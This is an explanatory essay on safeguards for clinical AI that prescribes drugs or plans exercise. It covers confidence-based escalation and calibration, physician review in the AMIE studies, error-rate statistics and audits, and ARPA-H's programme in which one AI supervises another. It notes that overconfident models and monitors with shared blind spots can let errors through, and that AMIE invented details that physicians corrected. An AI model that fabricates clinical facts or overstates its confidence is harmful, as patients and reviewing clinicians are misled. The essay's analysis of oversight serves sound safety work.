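Hard limits are most dependable outside the language model, where a persuasive but wrong answer can't override them. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) describes a heart failure system that Atman Health, an American company, is building this way. A language model reads the records and talks to patients, but a separate rules engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria makes the drug decisions. The engine checks for reasons to exclude a drug before proposing it and records the logic behind each recommendation.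 A cardiologist can therefore inspect the rules in advance, as with a refill protocol. However, the engine still depends on the language model for facts, so if the model misses a patient's mention of ibuprofen, the engine will apply its rules without that information.

A limit on each change the AI makes also needs a limit on the total change. The 62-year-old woman's AI may add five minutes to each walk every fortnight. With no other limit, it could lengthen her walks from 20 minutes to two and a half hours within a year.

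Limits can also be too strict. Heart failure patients often need four types of drug, which doctors introduce one or more at a time, raising the doses over months. Hodson reports that in major registries only about 1 per cent of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of these types. An AI restricted to very low maximum doses would rarely cause an overdose, but it would leave most of these patients undertreated.

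### When the AI should call a clinician

Nobody can write a rule for every case, so the AI also needs a way to refer uncertain cases to a clinician. In confidence-based escalation, the AI estimates its chance of being wrong and refers the case if the estimate is too high.

Suppose a review costs 10 units, mostly clinician time, and a wrong decision costs 1,000. If reviewers catch every error, the AI should act alone only when:

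chance of error × 1,000 < 10

Acting alone is therefore better than a review only if the chance of error is below 1 per cent. The expected loss from acting alone is 5 units when the chance of error is 0.5 per cent and 30 units when it is 3 per cent, compared with 10 units for a review.

The threshold depends on how much harm an error or a delay would do. If a poor walking plan for a healthy adult does only 100 units of harm, the AI can act alone up to a 10 per cent chance of error. If waiting for a review adds 20 units of harm because a patient's tablets run out, the threshold for her renewal rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Reviewers also miss errors, which makes a review worth less. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' sepsis study stopped 83 per cent of unsafe doses, and at that rate the original 1 per cent threshold rises to about 1.2 per cent.

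The rule works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated. An overconfident system might estimate a 0.5 per cent chance of error for each of 1,000 renewals but get 3 per cent of them wrong.

| For 1,000 renewals | If the AI's estimate were right | At the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 5 | 30 |
| Cost if the AI acts alone | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost if a clinician reviews them all | 10,000 | 10,000 |

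The stated 0.5 per cent is below the threshold, so the AI acts alone every time. The clinic believes it is saving 5,000 units when it is losing 20,000.

LaRocco and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks' confidence estimates are often inaccurate, and that those from language models tend to be too high. Developers can compare these estimates with actual results and adjust them to match. A clinic can make a rough check by reviewing 200 decisions for which the AI gave a 0.5 per cent chance of error. It should find about one error if that estimate is right, and about six if the true rate is 3 per cent.

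A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of patients. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have kidney disease, and the AI gets 5 per cent of their renewals wrong but only 0.26 per cent of the others. The overall rate is still 0.5 per cent, so the clinic would have to check the kidney patients separately to find the problem.

Having an AI consult a clinician more often isn't always safer. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between failing to raise a risk and interrupting clinicians so often that they develop alert fatigue and stop paying attention. If extra referrals make a GP skim each one, she will miss some errors she would otherwise have caught.

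Most of the American prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed considered calibrated escalation essential, but showing that it prevents harm would take a trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without it.

### A balanced choice or an unfamiliar patient

When the AI refers a decision to a clinician, the screen should show whether its uncertainty is aleatoric (several options are reasonable) or epistemic (it has data on too few similar patients).

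| | Balanced choice (aleatoric) | Unfamiliar patient (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug example | A patient needs a second blood pressure drug, and two common types would suit her equally well | A patient takes a new cancer drug that almost nobody in the training data took |
| Exercise example | A healthy beginner could get fit by cycling or by brisk walking | A patient has a rare muscle disease in which hard exercise can damage muscle |
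| Would more training data help? | Not much | Yes, if it included similar patients |
| What the clinician should see | The options and how they differ | The patient's data and the reason there is no recommendation |

Developers can try to separate the two by training several models on slightly different samples of the same data. Suppose four models choose between drugs A and B. If each gives A a 50 per cent chance of being better, the choice looks balanced. If two give A 95 per cent and two give it 5 per cent, the average is also 50 per cent, but the disagreement suggests that the models have too little relevant data. Reporting only the average hides this difference. The method can still fail, because all four models can confidently agree and be wrong about a patient unlike anyone in their data.

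When the options are about equally good, showing several acceptable ones lets the clinician and patient use information the AI may not have. For example, one type of blood pressure drug can cause swollen ankles and another makes people urinate more often, so a bus driver may strongly prefer the first. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* likewise recommends showing reasonable alternatives to an exercise plan.

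A list might also lead physicians to give too little attention to a good treatment it leaves out. In the sepsis experiments, seeing diuretics mentioned made physicians much more likely to prescribe them. The list should probably include doing nothing for now whenever that is reasonable.

LaRocco and colleagues recommend that the AI abstain when a patient is unfamiliar to it, so that its guess doesn't sway the clinician. Many systems haven't had this option. LaRocco and colleagues cite a 2021 paper that found no way to abstain in four widely cited medical models.

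A blank screen can also mislead clinicians, as withheld predictions may have done in the respiratory failure study. When an AI withholds a prediction, it should therefore display a message that it has too little data on patients like this one.

A missing test is a more ordinary problem. If the 62-year-old's last potassium result is 14 months old, the screen should show her doctor that she needs a blood test. A list of drugs, or only a warning that the AI's advice is uncertain, won't help the doctor much.

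### Settings for the clinician, the task and the patient

A clinic can also vary how much the AI may do. The right amount depends on the task and the patient as well as the clinician's role, so a single setting for each role would be crude. For the 62-year-old, the clinic could let the AI lengthen her walks up to 40 minutes, require her GP's approval for renewals until she has a new blood test, and suspend both permissions if she reports chest pain. A physiotherapist could raise the 40-minute limit, while a GP without exercise training might have to ask a physiotherapist to do it.

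Patients' wishes matter too. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes a fictional 16-year-old with chronic kidney disease who struggles to keep to a low-salt diet at school. His parent wants him to follow the rules, he wants a normal life with his friends, and his doctor wants to protect his kidneys. The paper proposes an AI that shows all three the same information and leaves the decisions to them. The AI's autonomy would depend on the patient's stage of development, the complexity of the task and each person's role. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it doesn't specify how much autonomy would suit a given patient.

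Detailed settings protect patients only if someone keeps them up to date. If the 62-year-old starts a new drug, a permission that was safe last month may no longer be safe. The software could return to a cautious default after any new diagnosis or drug, though this would mean more work for her GP.

### A physician reviews the plan later

Google has tested a version of AMIE, its conversational medical AI, that does much of the work but leaves the treatment decision to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, which interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. A second AI component checks each message for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. AMIE then drafts a clinical note, with a diagnosis and a plan, and a message to the patient. A physician reads both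 alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The review can happen well after the interview, but the patient gets no diagnosis or plan until the physician approves it. This design counts as approval before action on the working scale.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Experienced physicians reviewed notes by AMIE, by less experienced physicians, and by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who had written them. The reviewers sent AMIE's message, edited or not, in 93 per cent of scenarios. According to an automated check, AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 82 per cent of scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for the less experienced physicians and 63 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Neither group had been trained to interview patients without giving advice,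 so the comparison probably underrates them.

Independent raters found no significant improvement in AMIE's diagnoses or plans after the physicians edited them, and in 22 per cent of scenarios they thought the edited diagnosis was worse. The raters approved of the physician's final decision in only half of AMIE's cases.

The physicians' review may still have been useful. They consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented, and some edits that raters disliked, such as cutting AMIE's long explanations, may have been matters of taste. But the study is better evidence that physicians can run such a system than that their approval improves the plans.

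Pakianathan and colleagues call for summaries whose statements users can trace to the underlying data. If an AI says the 62-year-old averages 140 minutes of activity a week, her physiotherapist should be able to click on the figure and see the readings. Such links make false statements easier to catch, but they can't reveal what the AI left out. In one AMIE scenario, the AI missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The physician could find the omission only by reading the transcript.

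Vedadi and colleagues also describe services with other arrangements. At the French company Alan, a GP must rate every reply from a chat agent called Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over. In India, a chatbot for community health workers sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The Indian design needs much less expert time, but it works only if the chatbot correctly identifies the questions it can't answer.

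In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) later tested AMIE with real patients, having it interview 100 of them before urgent appointments at a Boston primary care practice. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one. Raters who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in safety between its treatment plans and those of the patients' clinicians, but they judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Neither the patients nor their clinicians saw AMIE's treatment plans, so nobody delegated a treatment decision to it.

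*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE's treatment planning with that of 21 primary care physicians in 100 simulated cases that each ran over several visits, and specialists judged AMIE's reasoning at least as good. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a larger trial with real patients in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The trial, with the American provider Included Health, was subject to ethics approval. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described it as ongoing.

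### What 250 good results can prove

A developer can also earn authority for an AI in stages, starting with a doctor approving every decision. Utah planned to use this approach for prescription renewals. It is hard to know how many good results justify moving to the next stage.

Suppose reviewers find no serious error in 250 independent cases. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up yet. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this record, set the chance of seeing no errors to 5 per cent:

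(1 − error rate)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

The answer is about 1.2 per cent. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Utah's original agreement covered 250 patients in the first phase and 1,250 in the first two phases combined. Showing that the AI's serious error rate was below the 1 per cent threshold in the earlier example would take about 300 cases without a serious error, so even a perfect first phase would fall slightly short. A single serious error in 250 cases would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.9 per cent.

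None of the 100 AMIE chats had a safety stop, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3 per cent. This rate doesn't measure how often AMIE made errors, because supervisors were also told to correct its mistakes with the patient after the chat.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If reviewers notice 83 per cent, the limit after 250 clean cases rises to about 1.4 per cent. The figures also assume that the cases are independent. If 40 patients take the same drug and the AI applies the same rule to all of them, the 40 cases may reveal little more than one or two would. If the company changes the model, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

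After release, a clinic can audit a sample of decisions. Some American physicians already check a share of nurse practitioners' charts or prescriptions under written agreements. But a small sample can miss serious errors. If an AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of those renewals are seriously wrong, a random 5 per cent sample has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10 per cent sample has a 65 per cent chance. Over a year, the audit would give the clinic a fair idea of the error rate, but too late to help most of the patients affected.

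Auditors will find more errors if they concentrate on riskier cases, such as prescriptions for patients with kidney disease or exercise plans for people with heart conditions. They should still check some cases at random, including ones where the AI was very confident, or they will miss errors made by an overconfident system. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* suggests keeping a record of the AI's sources, version changes, human overrides and escalations. Without that record, an auditor may see that a walking plan was too hard but not find out why.

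### ADVOCATE: one AI supervising another

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, is funding AI agents for people with heart disease and aims to reduce the need for clinicians' routine approval. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* describes agents that can adjust appointments, medications, diet and exercise by themselves. A clinician would prescribe the agent to a patient, and a second AI would supervise the agent.

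ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) requires a supervising AI to determine whether each output can safely proceed or should go to a clinician. The supervising AI can also put the agent into a safe mode if its reasoning deteriorates. Health systems must require clinician approval in high-risk situations. For other decisions, the stated goal is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve an AI's output before it takes effect.

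In September 2026, ARPA-H chose Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc to build the programme's patient-facing agents, starting with heart failure, and Stanford University to build the supervising AI. Updoc's design, like Atman's, uses rules written by clinicians to check every action before it happens. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their health systems. Kaiser will first use shadow mode, in which nobody acts on the AI's decisions, so that researchers can safely compare them with what clinicians did. The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts. If the programme keeps to its 39-month plan, the final trials against usual care will end around December 2029.

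The programme's targets allow a serious error rate of up to 5 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in the second. Both are well above the 1 per cent threshold in the earlier example. The targets apply to tests with synthetic data and simulated patients, and the supervising AI should stop some of the errors.

How much the supervising AI helps depends on which errors it catches. Its second-year target for judging the agent's accuracy is above 95 per cent. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions, 30 of them seriously wrong, and the supervising AI correctly judges 95 per cent of both the good and the bad ones. It would send about 77 decisions to clinicians, including 28 or 29 of the errors, and miss the other one or two. At the earlier costs, the total would be about 2,300 units, compared with 10,000 for reviewing every decision.

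That result would be excellent, but it depends on the two AIs making different mistakes. If the supervising AI missed half the errors because it had the same gaps in its training, 15 errors would get through at a cost of 15,000 units, and reviewing everything would be cheaper. ARPA-H requires the two systems to be developed separately, partly to avoid this. But both will probably be built on general language models trained on much the same medical literature, so someone should test whether they miss the same cases.

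The programme also treats exercise more lightly than medication. ARPA-H lists prescription changes among the functions that count as a medical device, but lists virtual physical therapy among the "non-device" functions. Many of the patients will have heart failure or have recently had a heart attack, and a badly chosen exercise could be as dangerous for them as a wrong dose, so the supervising AI should check exercise advice as well as prescription changes.

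### Whether safeguards leave any autonomy

LaRocco and colleagues want a prescribing AI to abstain when unsure, explain its uncertainty and record its reasoning for each decision. They expect these safeguards to leave the AI little autonomy.

If an AI's chance of error is above the threshold for 900 of 1,000 patients, clinicians will decide those 900 cases, as they should. But if a well-calibrated AI's chance of error is below the threshold for 950 patients, it will decide those 950 cases alone, even with every safeguard working. How many decisions the AI makes alone depends on its reliability and the harm its mistakes could cause.

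Automated insulin delivery is a counterexample. The software works within limits that people set, but it adjusts the dose throughout the day without anyone's approval.

LaRocco and colleagues consider a similar objection. Doctors use many drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that they help. Regulators of self-driving cars have relied more on limiting where the cars may operate and investigating accidents than on having each decision explained. On this view, a prescribing AI could likewise be safe because its task is narrow. LaRocco and colleagues reply that once an AI has authority to prescribe, someone needs a record of its uncertainty for each decision, to determine when it should act and who should be responsible for the result.

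Their reply is most convincing for drugs whose harms appear late. Rising potassium may go unnoticed for weeks, so the AI's uncertainty at renewal could be the only early warning. The reply is less convincing for a healthy person's walking plan, where sensible limits and a question about symptoms after each walk might be enough.

Safeguards leave people to decide which cases the AI may handle and how much risk is acceptable, but those people may not be the patient's own clinicians. If a company sets the risk threshold, a GP could have very little say over an AI that meets all of LaRocco and colleagues' conditions.

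### The cost in clinician time

Safeguards use up some of the time AI is supposed to save. Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 renewals a month. Reading a draft takes 20 seconds, checking it against the record takes two minutes, and an escalated case takes five minutes because it is harder.

| Arrangement | Clinician time per month |
|---|---|
| Check every draft against the record | 33 hours |
| Read every draft without opening the record | 5.6 hours |
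| Escalate 10 per cent and audit 5 per cent of the rest | 9.8 hours |
| Escalate 2 per cent and audit 5 per cent of the rest | 3.3 hours |

With a reliable AI, escalation and a small audit take far less time than properly checking every draft, but at a 10 per cent escalation rate they take longer than skimming every draft. A clinic that considers only clinicians' hours might choose skimming, even though the clinicians would learn little about any patient and still be responsible for all 1,000 patients.

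The table leaves out the time needed to write limits, check calibration, investigate errors and update settings, though several clinics could share some of that work. The table also counts every hour as equally tiring, but a doctor who sees only escalated cases has no easy cases between the hard ones.

The physician time needed to supervise AMIE has varied between studies. In one, reviewing its work took about 40 per cent less physician time than a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. The physicians found reviewing demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long. In the Boston study, a physician watched each chat from start to finish and then spoke to the patient, who still had an ordinary appointment afterwards. That was reasonable for a first safety test, but no clinic could spare the physician time to do it routinely.

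AI-drafted exercise plans may not save clinicians any time. A physiotherapist who writes plans from scratch could save several minutes by editing a good draft. But a GP who now tells patients to "try to walk more" would spend longer checking an AI's plan than she spends on exercise advice today. Her patients might well be better off, but she would have to find the extra minutes in a ten-minute appointment.
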